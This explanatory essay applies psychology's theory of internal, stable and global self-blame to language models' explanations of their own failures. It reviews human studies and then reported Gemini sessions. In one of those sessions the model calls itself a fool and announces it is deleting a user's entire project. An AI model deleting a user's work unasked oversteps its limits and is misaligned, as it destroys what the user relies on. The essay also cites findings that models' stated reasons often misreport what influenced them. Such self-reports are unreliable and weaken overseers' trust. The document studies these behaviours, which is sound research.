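# Internal, Global and Stable Self-Blame in Language Model Responses to Failure

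## Failure, blame and explanatory style: the terms

A language model that fails at a task often explains why. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program, changes a setting, and finds that the tests fail. It might then write "I edited the wrong configuration file" or "I am clearly not capable of this". Both explanations place the cause in the model, but they have different implications for a second attempt. The model can check the first by looking at the file system and, if it is correct, find and edit the right file. The second gives the model nothing to check and no reason to expect the next edit to go better.

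Psychologists call a stated cause of an event an *attribution*, and a consistent pattern in one speaker's attributions across many events an *explanatory style*. They became interested in both because certain explanations of failure seemed to go with giving up and with depression. The terms may also be useful for describing language models. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) cites reports from 2025 that Google's Gemini deleted a whole project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. A harsh sentence or two in such an outburst is not enough to establish an explanatory style, and the theory behind the term sets further criteria.

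### The reformulated theory of helplessness

The theory began with experiments on dogs that Seligman and Maier ran in the 1960s, which Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recount in *From helplessness to controllability*. Dogs in one group could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first group. Its shocks stopped when the partner pressed the panel, and nothing it did itself could stop them. A third group received no shocks. Later, when all the dogs could escape shock by jumping a low barrier, the second group failed to learn to do so, while the other two groups learned well. Because the first two groups had received identical shocks, the difference between them had to come from control.

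In this work, an outcome O is uncontrollable when P(O | A) = P(O | not A) for every act A open to the animal, meaning that no act makes the outcome more or less likely. Seligman and Maier proposed that the animal learns this, expects it to hold in future, and so stops trying. Baratta and colleagues now think the original theory was backwards, because later neural evidence indicates that prolonged shock produces passivity by itself and that the animal instead learns that it has control. Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, extended the procedure to college students, using inescapable noise and insoluble problems instead of shock.

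The original learned helplessness hypothesis had problems when applied to people. *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) describes a father who does everything he can for a child with incurable leukaemia, and a student who studies endlessly, hires tutors and still fails. Both eventually give up, but only the student concludes that he is stupid. The original hypothesis could not distinguish the two cases. It also did not clearly explain why helplessness sometimes affects a person's whole life and sometimes only one part of it. For example, an accountant who loses his job may only stop looking for work, or he may also neglect his children and avoid his friends.

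Their reformulation adds a step. People who find themselves helpless ask why, and the answer they settle on shapes what they expect next. Abramson and colleagues sort the answers on three dimensions and attach a prediction to each:

- An *internal* cause lies in the speaker, an *external* one in the task, the tools, other people or circumstances. Internal causes predict a loss of self-esteem.
- A *stable* cause will persist, while an *unstable* one will pass. Stable causes predict helplessness that lasts or returns.
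- A *global* cause affects many activities, a *specific* one only the activity in question. Global causes predict helplessness that spreads to new situations.

Their example is a student who has done badly on the mathematics half of an entrance examination and faces the verbal half in an hour. If he blames a lack of intelligence, he will expect to fail both the verbal test and the mathematics test when he retakes it months later. If he blames a lack of mathematical ability, he will expect to fail only the retake, and if he blames exhaustion, only the verbal test. An explanation that is internal, stable and global is a *pessimistic attribution*. According to the theory, habitually giving such explanations makes a person prone to long and general depressions with low self-esteem.

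For the failed coding task, the three dimensions yield eight kinds of explanation:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Internal, global | "I am not a competent programmer." | "I have been careless with everything in this session." |
| Internal, specific | "I always get this file format wrong." | "I edited the wrong configuration file." |
| External, global | "Nothing runs properly on this machine." | "The network is down, so nothing works at the moment." |
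| External, specific | "This test calls a function that no longer exists." | "The test server timed out on that run." |

"I am clearly not capable of this" is internal and, on the natural reading, stable. Whether it is global depends on whether "this" refers to one bug or to programming in general. Readers can only tell from the surrounding text, which is sometimes ambiguous too.

Two features of the theory matter for evidence about models. First, an attribution does not produce helplessness directly. In the sequence Abramson and colleagues describe, a person perceives uncontrollable events, attributes them to a cause, and forms an expectation about the future, and only the expectation brings on the deficits. New evidence can interrupt this sequence, as it would if the student passed the next test and revised his opinion of himself. Second, internality does not predict giving up. The father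 blames leukaemia, an external cause, and still gives up. A study that measures only whether a speaker blames itself or its circumstances therefore covers the dimension that the theory connects with self-esteem, but omits stability and globality, which govern how long and how widely the speaker stops trying.

Abramson and colleagues also separated internal from external causes in an unusual way, by asking whether "relevant others" could have succeeded where the person failed. A schoolchild who cannot solve a problem that only professional mathematicians can solve has no reason to think less of herself. By that standard, a model that blames itself for failing to solve an unsolvable puzzle is mistaken, because no one else could have solved it either. Abramson and colleagues limited their claims to people and wrote that they did not know whether the theory applied to animals. The idea that it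 applies to language models is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

### Controllability and two kinds of self-blame

Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, treated *controllability*, whether a person could change the cause at will, as a separate dimension from locus (whether the cause is internal or external) and stability. He separated it because causes can share a locus and stability but differ in controllability. Effort, mood and fatigue are all internal and unstable, for example, but a person can decide to try harder and cannot simply decide to be less tired. In his theory, stability affects whether people expect to fail again, because a past failure predicts a future one only if its cause is still present. Controllability affects whether they feel guilt or shame. People who attribute a failure to lack of effort tend to feel guilty and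 try to make amends, whereas those who attribute it to low ability tend to feel ashamed and withdraw.

Weiner was doubtful about globality. The distinction between general and specific causes made sense to him, but no empirical study of how people group causes had found it. *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, his later review, still lists three properties: locus, stability and control. Globality therefore has less support than the other two parts of a pessimistic attribution, internality and stability, at least as a description of how people ordinarily think.

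The psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman made a related distinction between *behavioural* self-blame, which is directed at something one did, and *characterological* self-blame, which is directed at what one is. Glinder and Compas (1999) illustrate the latter with "I blame myself for being the person I am". They explain that she expected it to do harm because it carries the belief that nothing one does can change the cause. That belief need not be present, since a thesis, *Perceived modifiability of self-blame attributions for negative life events*, found that people often regard their character as changeable too. A rater should therefore judge whether the belief is present from what the speaker says about change, not from the mention of a trait.

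Internal attribution is therefore not a problem in itself. "I misread the file" is internal, but it is also unstable, specific, behavioural and open to correction, and if it is true, it is the most useful thing the speaker could say. Saying instead that the file was confusing may be kinder to the speaker, but it would lead people to fix the wrong thing. Counting apologies, or sentences in which the speaker takes the blame, would not distinguish the most helpful explanations from the least helpful.

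### What a model is, and where its explanations come from

Some of these distinctions change when the speaker is a language model. A model consists of a large set of numbers, its *weights*, which developers adjust during training and which ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. It writes a small piece of text at a time. Before each piece, it reprocesses the *context*, which consists of the instructions, the user's messages, any tool results, and everything the model has written so far.

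Fixed weights give "stable" a rather literal meaning. A weakness in the weights persists across conversations until the developers retrain the model, while a misreading may not recur on the next attempt. A model's promise to be more careful in future doesn't carry over to the next conversation unless the system around the model saves notes.

Within a conversation, however, an explanation stays in the context and can influence what follows. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that when small models had just seen one of their own commands fail, the record of the failure made them *more* likely to write the same command again. This happened on every model tested. The cause was the wording of the failed command in the context, not a misunderstanding of the error message. The experiments did not concern self-blame, but they make it reasonable to ask whether a sentence like "I am not capable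 of this" also affects the text after it.

Developers train a model in two broad stages. The first teaches it to predict text, much of it written by people, and produces a *base model*. Even a base model can serve as a crude assistant, according to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, because it continues a dialogue between a "User" and an "Assistant" with what such an assistant would plausibly say. The second stage, *post-training*, promotes some kinds of response, suppresses others, and produces an *instruct model*, the kind that most people use. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the first stage teaches a model to simulate many characters and that the second draws out and refines one of them. If they are right, a self-blaming manner could originate in human writing and then grow or shrink in post-training. Comparing a base model with its instruct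 version is a way to find out, and Soligo and colleagues made that comparison for expressions of distress. Post-training may also include *character training*, which aims directly at personality. Anthropic introduced it with its Claude 3 models, according to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*.

Many current models write out a *reasoning trace*, a stretch of working, before they answer. The trace may not reveal the real cause of an error, because *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) cites earlier findings that such traces need not be faithful to the computation that produced the answer. An *agent* is a model running in a loop with tools. It issues a command, a program executes it, the result enters the context, and the model continues. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) adds long-term memory to this description. Agents matter here because they fail in ways one can check, and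 because they have to act again after a failure.

The boundary of a model's "self" is also a practical matter. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, requires engineers to find out where a failure came from before they retrain anything. When feasible, the system replays the failed case, varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently, and it labels the cause "unknown" when no single cause stands out. A workable convention is therefore to count whatever the model computed or wrote as internal, and the instructions, tools, files and user messages it received as external.

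Researchers often use a *judge model*, a second model that scores text against a written rubric, because there are too many transcripts for people to read. The meaning of the score depends on the rubric. Soligo and colleagues had their judge assign a *frustration score*, which rates negative emotional language from 0 to 10. A response that only says "I GIVE UP" could score high on that scale without stating a cause for the failure.

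### Four separate questions

Evidence about a model's explanations can bear on any of four questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others:

1. What does the model say caused the failure?
2. Is that true?
3. Does saying it affect what the model does afterwards?
4. Does it reflect a lasting disposition?

Psychologists have a method for analyzing what people say about the causes of events, Content Analysis of Verbatim Explanations (CAVE), which can also be applied to what a model says. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses Weiner's dimensions to study how models judge responsibility and blame in others, but does not assume that the dimensions describe how a model works inside. The same caution is sensible when studying self-blame. No published study appears to have rated models' explanations of their own failures for internality, stability and globality together.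 Most existing measurements cover frustration, or whether blame is internal or external, and conclusions about explanatory style are inferences from them.

Checking whether a model's explanation is true requires evidence from outside the explanation. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compared answers with counterfactual ones to establish whether a user's suggestion had influenced a model. When it had, nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged the influence in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. Fluent explanations are not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) found that a model which readily diagnosed its own stereotyping after the fact was also the least accurate of the six she tested. A wrong explanation also does not show that the model lacked the information. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based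 Agentic Systems* (2026), a simple classifier using Qwen 7B's internal activity identified the step where an agent's task had gone wrong 48 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the best method of asking the model.

A pessimistic attribution can be true. Small models cannot do some tasks, and users are better off knowing this. Abramson and colleagues advised therapists to change only unrealistic attributions for failure, and the same qualification applies to training a model to avoid pessimistic attributions.

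It is hard to establish whether a self-blaming explanation affects a model's later behaviour, because the weakness that made the model fail may also have made it write that explanation. Models that blame themselves might then do worse even if the explanation had no effect. A proper test holds the failure fixed, changes only the explanation in the context, and compares the model's later behaviour.

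One transcript, however dramatic, cannot show a lasting disposition. The pattern has to recur across different failures, and it should persist when the wording and the model's role change. Role is a concern because *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports that models show something like the human tendency to blame circumstances for one's own failures but character for those one observes in others.

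None of the four questions requires deciding whether models feel anything. The prediction about self-esteem comes closest, but its counterpart in a model is how the model describes itself, which a rater can score. Soligo and colleagues treat distress the same way, defining it as explicit negative language in a model's responses. They also looked for emotion in the internal activity of Google's Gemma model and found that further training suppressed it there as well as in the text, but they leave open whether distressed outputs reflect genuine states that would matter morally. A researcher can also leave that question open while comparing "I am clearly not capable of this" with the model's record on similar tasks, or deleting the sentence to see whether the next attempt changes.

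## What studies of people found

The prediction that pessimistic attributions harm performance comes from research on people. In most of that research, psychologists measure how people tend to explain bad events and check whether those explanations correlate with depression, poor results or quitting. In a smaller number of experiments, researchers deliberately make participants fail and observe what happens next. Very few experiments also change how participants explain the failure, and only those can show directly that an explanation does harm.

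### The Attributional Style Questionnaire

Much of the correlational work uses a questionnaire that Peterson, Semmel and colleagues introduced in *The Attributional Style Questionnaire* (1982). Respondents read 12 hypothetical events, half good and half bad, write down the one major cause of each, and rate that cause on three 7-point scales for internality, stability and globality (Seligman, *Attributional Style Questionnaire*). Someone who imagines failing to get a job might write "I interview badly" and rate the cause as very internal, very stable and fairly specific. Because respondents rate the causes themselves, the scores reflect what they believe about each cause, which an outside reader would have to guess from the written answer.

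Researchers often add the three ratings for bad events into a single composite, where a high score means pessimism. This loses information that matters to the theory. Suppose one respondent blames her own passing mistakes and averages 7 for internality, 3 for stability and 2 for globality. Another blames lasting, widespread circumstances and averages 2, 5 and 5. Both score 12. According to the reformulated theory, the first should lose some self-esteem but recover soon, while the second should keep her self-esteem but stay passive for longer.

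The questionnaire gives everyone the same events, so differences in scores cannot come from some people having had worse luck. But the events are imaginary. In *Comparing two attributional models of job performance in retail sales* (Silvester, Patterson and Ferguson, 2003), ten shop assistants who tried the questionnaire had difficulty naming a single cause for an imagined outcome and working out what the three scales meant. Content Analysis of Verbatim Explanations uses explanations that people have already given of events in their own lives, so the events are real but differ from person to person.

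### Depression

In *Attributional Style in Depression* (1986), Sweeney, Anderson and Bailey pooled 104 studies with nearly 15,000 participants. People who made pessimistic attributions tended to be more depressed, with low to moderate correlations. But most of the studies measured attributions and depression at the same time, so they cannot show whether the attributions came before the depression or were a symptom of it.

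Longitudinal studies provide better evidence. *Relation Between Attributional Style and Subsequent Depressive Symptoms* (Huang, 2015) combined 52 of them, with 12,594 participants, and found a moderate correlation between a pessimistic style for negative events and later symptoms. A moderate correlation is conventionally about 0.3, which would mean that the two measures share roughly 9 percent of their variation. Measuring style first does not by itself show that it contributes to later symptoms, because depression often lasts. People who were already depressed when they filled in the questionnaire may still be depressed months later, whether or not their style had any effect. It is more informative to compare people who start with equal symptoms but different styles.

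*Causal Explanations as a Risk Factor for Depression* (Peterson and Seligman, 1984) presents the pessimistic style as a risk factor that operates when bad events occur. Barnett and Gotlib accordingly class the theory as a diathesis-stress model, in which a lasting vulnerability produces illness only under stress. They point out that the common prospective designs usually test only whether the vulnerability predicts depression on average. A study of people who had an uneventful year could therefore find no link between the style and depression even if the theory were right.

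*Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976) induced failure in the laboratory, using Hiroto and Seligman's procedure of giving students insoluble problems and then testing them on anagrams. The insoluble problems made anagram performance worse, and nondepressed students who had received them showed deficits like those of depressed students who had not. Depressed students improved greatly when they attributed their failure to the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence. This is better evidence that attributions have an effect than any correlation with symptoms. However, "I am incompetent" differs from "these problems are hard" in locus and globality, and probably in stability too, so the result does not show which of the three made the difference.

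### Insurance agents, shop assistants and swimmers

Selling life insurance seemed a good test case outside the laboratory because it involves constant rejection. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that about half of new hires quit within a year at the company where Seligman began this research. Seligman and Schulman (1986) gave the questionnaire to 94 experienced agents and found that the more optimistic half had sold 37 percent more insurance in their first two years than the more pessimistic half. These agents answered after making the sales, so success could have made them optimistic. The sample also left out everyone who had already quit. A second group of 104 recruits provides stronger evidence because they answered on joining, before making any sales. The optimistic recruits went on to sell more and were more likely to stay. The study is still correlational, and a generally cheerful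 temperament could explain both their optimistic answers and their success.

Corr and Gray (1996) repeated the work with 130 British agents and again found a link between how agents explained events and how much they sold. But explanations of good events predicted sales better than explanations of bad ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that pessimists sell less because failure makes them helpless.

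Silvester and colleagues tested the helplessness account directly among 452 shop assistants. Their questionnaire described realistic encounters with customers, such as a woman who tries ten perfumes and buys none. Respondents chose between a cause the assistant could control ("You did not try to sell the perfumes") and one she could not ("The customer just wanted to try the perfumes"). Assistants who blamed failures on something they could control in themselves got slightly higher ratings from managers (a correlation of .11), whereas the helplessness account predicts better performance from those who blame outside causes. This correlation disappeared once the analysis took explanations of successes into account. Taking credit for successes did predict ratings, but explanations of successes and failures together accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation.

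The shop study does not refute the theory about pessimistic attributions, because its questions did not include an internal cause that was also stable and global. It counts against the simpler advice to blame failure on something outside oneself. Silvester and colleagues also note that people who always blame failure on outside causes have little reason to learn from it.

None of these studies of selling controlled the failures people met. *Explanatory Style as a Mechanism of Disappointing Athletic Performance* (Seligman, Nolen-Hoeksema and colleagues, 1990) is the best-known attempt to do so, in a study of two elite university swimming teams. The researchers first followed 47 swimmers through a season. Coaches, who did not know the questionnaire scores, rated every competitive swim against what they expected of that swimmer. Pessimists had more unexpectedly poor swims, even after allowing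 for sex and for the coaches' predictions of how each swimmer would respond to defeat. The score for bad events alone predicted poor swims less well than the full score, which also covered good events.

After the season, 33 of the swimmers swam their best event. To simulate a defeat, the coach then told them a time that was falsely slow, by 1.5 seconds over 100 metres and 5 seconds over 500. They swam again after about half an hour of rest. The ratio of the second time to the true first time averaged .995 for the optimistic half and 1.016 for the pessimistic half, so the optimists got slightly faster and the pessimists slower. In a one-minute race the gap would be about 1.3 seconds, a large margin at that level. The difference between the two halves fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p < .059), but a regression that used the swimmers' full range of scores found a clearer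 effect (p < .005).

People often have this experiment in mind when they say that pessimistic explanations make performance worse. The researchers gave every swimmer a falsely slow time, so they had no comparison group to show whether the pessimists would have slowed down on a second swim anyway. They measured each swimmer's explanatory style but could not assign it, so pessimists may have differed from optimists in other ways, such as anxiety. They also did not record how the swimmers explained the slow time. It is plausible that the pessimists' style led them to explain the slow time pessimistically and that this explanation slowed them down, but the experiment did not test this directly.

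### Changing the explanation

Dweck (1975) worked with twelve children whose performance collapsed after failure, and tried to change how they explained it. She gave half of them training in which they only succeeded, and taught the other half to take responsibility for their failures and attribute them to insufficient effort. When the children later failed at problems in a different setting, those who had experienced only success still deteriorated badly, while those who had learned the new explanation held steady or improved. The second group still blamed themselves, but for something they could change. Kamins and Dweck later drew on this work to argue that criticizing a child's traits should produce more helplessness than criticizing effort or strategy.

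Silvester and colleagues review experiments in which adults showed a similar pattern in a persuasion task. Anderson and Jennings (1980) led people to attribute an initial failure either to a poor strategy or to low ability. Those who blamed their strategy improved more with practice. Jennings (1979) found that such people also changed strategies more often and made better appeals. This may explain the benefit, since a person who thinks the method was wrong has a reason to try another. These experiments come close to the comparison that the swimming study lacked, because the researchers influenced the explanation and then observed further attempts. Both explanations were internal, so locus cannot have produced the difference.

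Wilson and Linville (1982), in *Improving the Academic Performance of College Freshmen*, tested the idea on 40 first-year university students who were worried about their work. They told a randomly chosen half that grades tend to improve, and gave the control group no such information. The first group read survey results, including that 62 percent of older students had raised their grades significantly since their first semester. They also watched interviews in which four older students described steady improvement. The interviews were accurate except for the grades. Wilson and Linville did not tell the students what had caused their own difficulties, hoping they would infer a temporary cause.

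Treated students answered 70 percent of sample graduate-examination questions correctly, compared with 58 percent in the control group. By the end of their second year, one of the 20 treated students had left the university, compared with five of the 20 controls (p = .059). Among the 30 students who stayed and released their records, grade averages rose by 0.34 points on a 4-point scale in the treated group and fell by 0.05 in the control group.

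The grade result is weaker than it appears. The treated students started with a lower average than the untreated students, 2.58 against 2.87. Adding the changes gives final averages of about 2.92 for the treated students and 2.82 for the untreated, a gap of a tenth of a point. Much of the treated group's gain could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Wilson and Linville thought this unlikely because the initial difference was not statistically significant, but conceded that they could not rule it out. Block and Lanning published a secondary analysis, "Attribution therapy requestioned", in 1984.

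There is also little evidence that students' attributions changed. Wilson and Linville asked students how far stable and unstable causes explained their problems, but the answers were not useful. Treated students did expect larger long-term improvements, but the correlation between expected and actual improvement was negative and not significant (−.31). The researchers also asked half of each group to list reasons why grades might rise. This improved the students' mood for a week at most and had no detectable effect on their behaviour. Wilson and Linville concluded that people generate verbal explanations partly independently of the processes that guide their behaviour. If so, getting someone to explain a failure more hopefully may have no effect on their next attempt.

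Later experiments have been mostly encouraging. *Improving the Academic Performance of College Students with Brief Attributional Interventions* (Wilson, Damiani and Shelton, 2002) reports two more studies by Wilson and Linville. Across all three, the intervention improved grades by 0.41 points for men and 0.13 for women. No other study found that sex difference, and Wilson and colleagues think it was spurious. They also reviewed the other randomised experiments they could find with college students, about ten since 1982, and all reported some benefit. It remained unclear why the interventions helped, because the studies had conflicting results on whether expectations or attributions had changed. A few results hinted at harm. In one experiment, retraining lowered test scores among students who had watched a dull and ineffective lecturer, although a companion experiment did not find this effect.

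Modern versions are called attributional retraining. Perry, Chipperfield and colleagues reviewed this work in *Attribution-based treatment interventions in some achievement settings* and concluded that it helps college students adapt to competitive courses. Perry and Hamm (2017) are similarly positive. Perry also ran some of the trials, so these assessments are not independent, but the trials have become much larger. In *Attribution-based motivation treatment efficacy in an online learning environment*, researchers randomly assigned 806 first-year students to retraining or to a stress-reduction programme. Among students who seldom connected new material with what they already knew, those who received retraining scored nearly a letter grade higher on a test five months later. This design improves on Wilson and Linville's because the comparison group also received an active treatment, so attention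 from researchers can no longer explain the gap.

*An attribution-based motivation treatment to assist first-generation college students reframe academic setbacks* provides some of the missing evidence about how retraining works. In that randomised study, retraining made students less likely to attribute results to uncontrollable causes, a tendency that predicted lower grades, and strengthened their belief that they had control over their academic results. *Improving attributional retraining*, a thesis that compared several ways of delivering the treatment with a neutral video, found no significant overall effect on grades, motivation or perceived control. Some gains appeared only in planned comparisons between particular groups. The positive result in the 806-student trial also concerns one kind of student, so retraining may not help everyone who fails.

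### Mood, consistency and accuracy

The most common objection to the correlational evidence is that mood may shape explanatory style. A depressed person may call herself incompetent because she is depressed, and stop when she recovers. Longitudinal studies that adjust for earlier symptoms partly address this objection, and experiments that assign the explanation address more of it. The swimming study also partly addresses it, because coaches rated optimists and pessimists as swimming equally well until the false defeat. But Seligman and colleagues acknowledge that explanatory style might merely accompany a more basic trait, such as a general tendency to negative emotion.

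Others have doubted whether people have a consistent style at all, and Cutrona, Russell and Jones titled a 1984 paper "Does attributional style exist?" The questionnaire gives some reason for caution. Among the swimmers, the bad-event score had a Cronbach's alpha of .76, a measure of how closely the items in a scale are related. For *k* items with an average correlation *r*, alpha is approximately *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If the calculation covered all eighteen ratings, six events on three scales, the average correlation between any two ratings was only about .15. A tendency that weak can still show up reliably over many events, which is the usual defence of the concept, but it does little to predict how a person will explain the next event.

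Pessimists in the swimming experiment could not have been right about why they did badly, because the poor time was fictitious. Outside the experiment, weak performers may blame their ability because it is the problem, and they would do badly again whatever they said. Seligman and colleagues reply that, in their sample, explanatory style did not correlate with how often coaches chose a swimmer to compete, and that they judged each swimmer against expectations or the swimmer's own earlier time. This makes talent an unlikely explanation of the swimming results, but it doesn't show that optimism helps people who lack talent.

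Wilson and colleagues assume that almost everyone a university admits can do the work, and that how these students explain their difficulties matters. They warn that telling a person who really cannot do a task that the difficulty is temporary may do her a disservice by keeping her at something she is bound to fail. The case for changing pessimistic attributions therefore applies to people who can succeed but have concluded that they can't.

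In the revised theory of helplessness, animals learn that they have control instead of learning that they are helpless. Maier and Seligman describe the neural mechanism in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016). Prolonged shock activates serotonin-releasing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a structure in the brainstem, which inhibits escape. When an animal detects that it has control, its medial prefrontal cortex suppresses those cells, and the animal keeps trying.

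The revision does not overturn the studies of attribution, which concern people's explanations and mostly involve ordinary setbacks rather than prolonged shock. A person's explanation of a failure may still affect what she expects and how hard she tries later. But if repeated failure can produce passivity without any belief about its cause, then when someone fails repeatedly, calls herself incompetent and gives up, her explanation may not be the reason she gave up. The repeated failure might have caused both.

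### What a fair test requires

A fair test in any other system should also give everyone in the failure group the same task, result and feedback. A comparison group should do the later task without having failed first. Participants must be able to do the later task, because otherwise a harmful explanation of the failure could not worsen their performance.

The researcher then has to assign attributions at random and check that participants accepted them. "I used the wrong method" and "I have no ability" are useful to compare because both are internal. A full test of the theory would vary locus, stability and globality separately, with a neutral remark of similar length as a baseline. Some of the assigned explanations should be true and others false, since a false but hopeful explanation could lead a participant to try the wrong remedy again.

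The test also needs a later task, scored by what participants do rather than how they describe themselves. Repeating the original kind of task after a delay would test the prediction about stability, and an unrelated task would test the prediction about globality. The later tasks should include a few that nobody can complete, because the right response to those is to stop.

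## Reports from deployed models

In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted screenshots in which the model insulted itself after failing at a task, usually programming. *Incident 1173* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, covers user reports from June to early August. These reports lack experimental controls, but they come from ordinary use, and news outlets quoted two of them at enough length to examine.

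### Two Gemini sessions

Duncan Haldane, a technology co-founder, posted the first of these Gemini responses on X in June. *Self-loathing AI* (Cook, 2025) reproduces the text, which begins "I quit. I am clearly not capable of solving this problem." Gemini then called the code and the test cursed, called itself a fool, and wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted. It said it was deleting the entire project, advised Haldane to find "a more competent assistant", and apologised. It ended by promising to delete all the files it had created.

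Later, Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* treated the deletion as a fact, and Soligo and colleagues also referred to a deleted project. The passage itself contains only the announcement. It is unclear whether Gemini meant the entire project, which could include Haldane's own work, or only the files Gemini had created.

The second session took place in July. According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'*, which credits Ars Technica, a Reddit user left Gemini debugging a compiler in the code editor Cursor and stepped away from the computer. At first, Gemini listed the errors it hoped a major rewrite had fixed and called itself "cautiously optimistic". Two attempts later, it called itself "an absolute fool" for missing an error in a macro, a piece of shorthand that expands into longer code. After four more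 attempts it wrote "I am defeated", then made more than twenty further attempts, during which it called itself "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man". In its final report, it said the bug was in its own brain. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually all possible and impossible universes, and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

In the July log, Gemini declared defeat but carried on, though this may be because the software around an agent can keep calling the model regardless of what it writes. In June, Gemini wrote that it was quitting. Neither case shows whether the self-criticism changed the quality of the next attempt.

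Other users reported similar language. According to Android Authority, Gemini called itself "useless" and an "idiot" after a Reddit user asked it to merge some old files. When the outlet's reporter asked Gemini about such messages, it replied that it had no feelings or sense of self. Details changed as the stories spread. A news report archived in the AI Incident Database says the July user was "building a new computer", while PC Gamer describes the project as a compiler.

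### What Gemini blamed

An informal reading of the quotations on the three dimensions gives a mixed result:

| Gemini's words | Locus | Stability | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am clearly not capable of solving this problem" | Internal | Stable | Specific |
| "The code is cursed, the test is cursed" | External | Probably stable | Specific |
| "I am a fool" | Internal | Stable | Global |
| "I can no longer be trusted" | Internal | Stable | Global |
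| "I will come back to this later with a fresh pair of eyes" | Internal, if it implies tiredness | Unstable | Unclear |
| "I am a disgrace" | No cause stated | No cause stated | No cause stated |

The first four quotations come from Haldane's screenshot. Within a few lines, Gemini attributed the failure to its inability to solve one problem, blamed the code and the test, and condemned itself in general. The words "this problem" limit the opening sentence to a single task. "I am a fool" is broad enough to count as global, but Gemini did not say that its foolishness made the test fail. A lenient reader would still count it as a cause, along with the code and the test, because Gemini called both of them cursed earlier in the same sentence. A strict reader would find no complete pessimistic attribution in the passage, since "I can no longer be trusted" is a conclusion Gemini drew from its mistakes,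 not a reason for them. A formal scoring scheme needs a rule for such sentences.

The passage is also inconsistent on Abramson and colleagues' question of whether relevant others could have succeeded. Recommending a more competent assistant implies that another assistant could solve the problem, but if the code really were cursed, that assistant would presumably fail too.

In the July outburst, Gemini wrote as if it felt disgraced before every possible universe. This enlarged the audience for its disgrace but not the range of activities at which it expected to fail, so the outburst only looks global. Its earlier statements, in which it named the macro error, are more informative. In PC Gamer's account, as the failures accumulated, Gemini went from citing specific causes to passing judgment on itself.

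The sentence about fresh eyes, from Business Insider's *Google says it's working on a fix for Gemini's self-loathing* (2025), is the only hopeful one in the table. Taken literally, it was sensible advice. A new session would have started without dozens of failed attempts in the context, and so without the tendency to repeat them that *Feedback That Backfires* found in small models.

### Google's explanation and later Gemini models

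On August 7, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied on X to a post showing the July text. He called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug", said Google was working to fix it, and added that "Gemini is not having that bad of a day". Google did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

A loop is a plausible explanation for the 86 repetitions. A model's own output stays in its context, so a phrase it has already repeated many times can become the most likely continuation. A loop explains less of the other evidence, because Haldane's screenshot contains none and the July session contained many differently worded insults before the repetition began. It also does not explain why Gemini repeated a self-condemnation rather than, say, a line of code.

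PC Gamer suggested that Gemini had absorbed the despair of programmers who write about their struggles online. Some of the wording fits this explanation, because Gemini's references to disgracing its family and being a broken man describe a person rather than a language model. This points to human writing as the source of the phrases, but it doesn't explain why Gemini used them so readily in 2025.

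Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes it as a new model, not a modification of an earlier one, so a fix to the summer's models may not have carried over. The card does not mention self-criticism or loops, but it lists "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" as one of two main risks.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a search for anomalies in the model's post-training output. In situations that seemed contradictory or impossible, Gemini 3 Pro expressed frustration in "overly emotional ways", sometimes along with the thought that its environment might be unrealistic. One reasoning trace contained the sentence "My trust in reality is fading" and a drawing, made of text characters, of someone flipping a table. These doubts were about the model's environment, whereas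 in July Gemini had criticized itself. The report gives no rate for these outbursts, and they came from training, not from conversations with users.

Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro came last among frontier models in the Center for AI Safety's "AI Wellbeing Index", which covers 500 realistic conversations. The index measures the share of interactions in which a model does not produce "confidently negative experiences". The interactions that scored badly include jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety rules), violent threats and users in crisis. The ranking is weak evidence about self-blame, because a model could do poorly on all of these without ever explaining a failure.

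### From screenshots to rates

The Gemini screenshots show that a deployed model produced this kind of text, and they preserve some of its wording. They don't show how often it happened, because people share strange outputs and rarely post sessions in which the model corrects a mistake and moves on. If one session in 100,000 ended in an outburst and people ran ten million sessions a day, there would be a hundred outbursts daily, enough to make a rare behaviour look common. In Thing of Things' *Interview with Yafah Edelman about AI welfare*, Edelman guesses that a Gemini "depressive spiral" is probably the most common way for an AI to have a bad time, and points out how many people use Gemini. Heavy use would raise the number of spirals even if the rate were low.

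Causes are also hard to identify from screenshots, which usually omit the instructions and earlier messages that shaped the response. Haldane said he was "genuinely impressed with the results" after he switched to encouraging Gemini, according to Futurism. The encouragement may have helped, but the improvement could also have come from a new session or an easier problem. Screenshots also leave out the failures that Gemini explained in an ordinary way, which are needed to judge whether it has a lasting style. Controlled experiments on Gemini and its smaller relative Gemma come closer to including both kinds of response.

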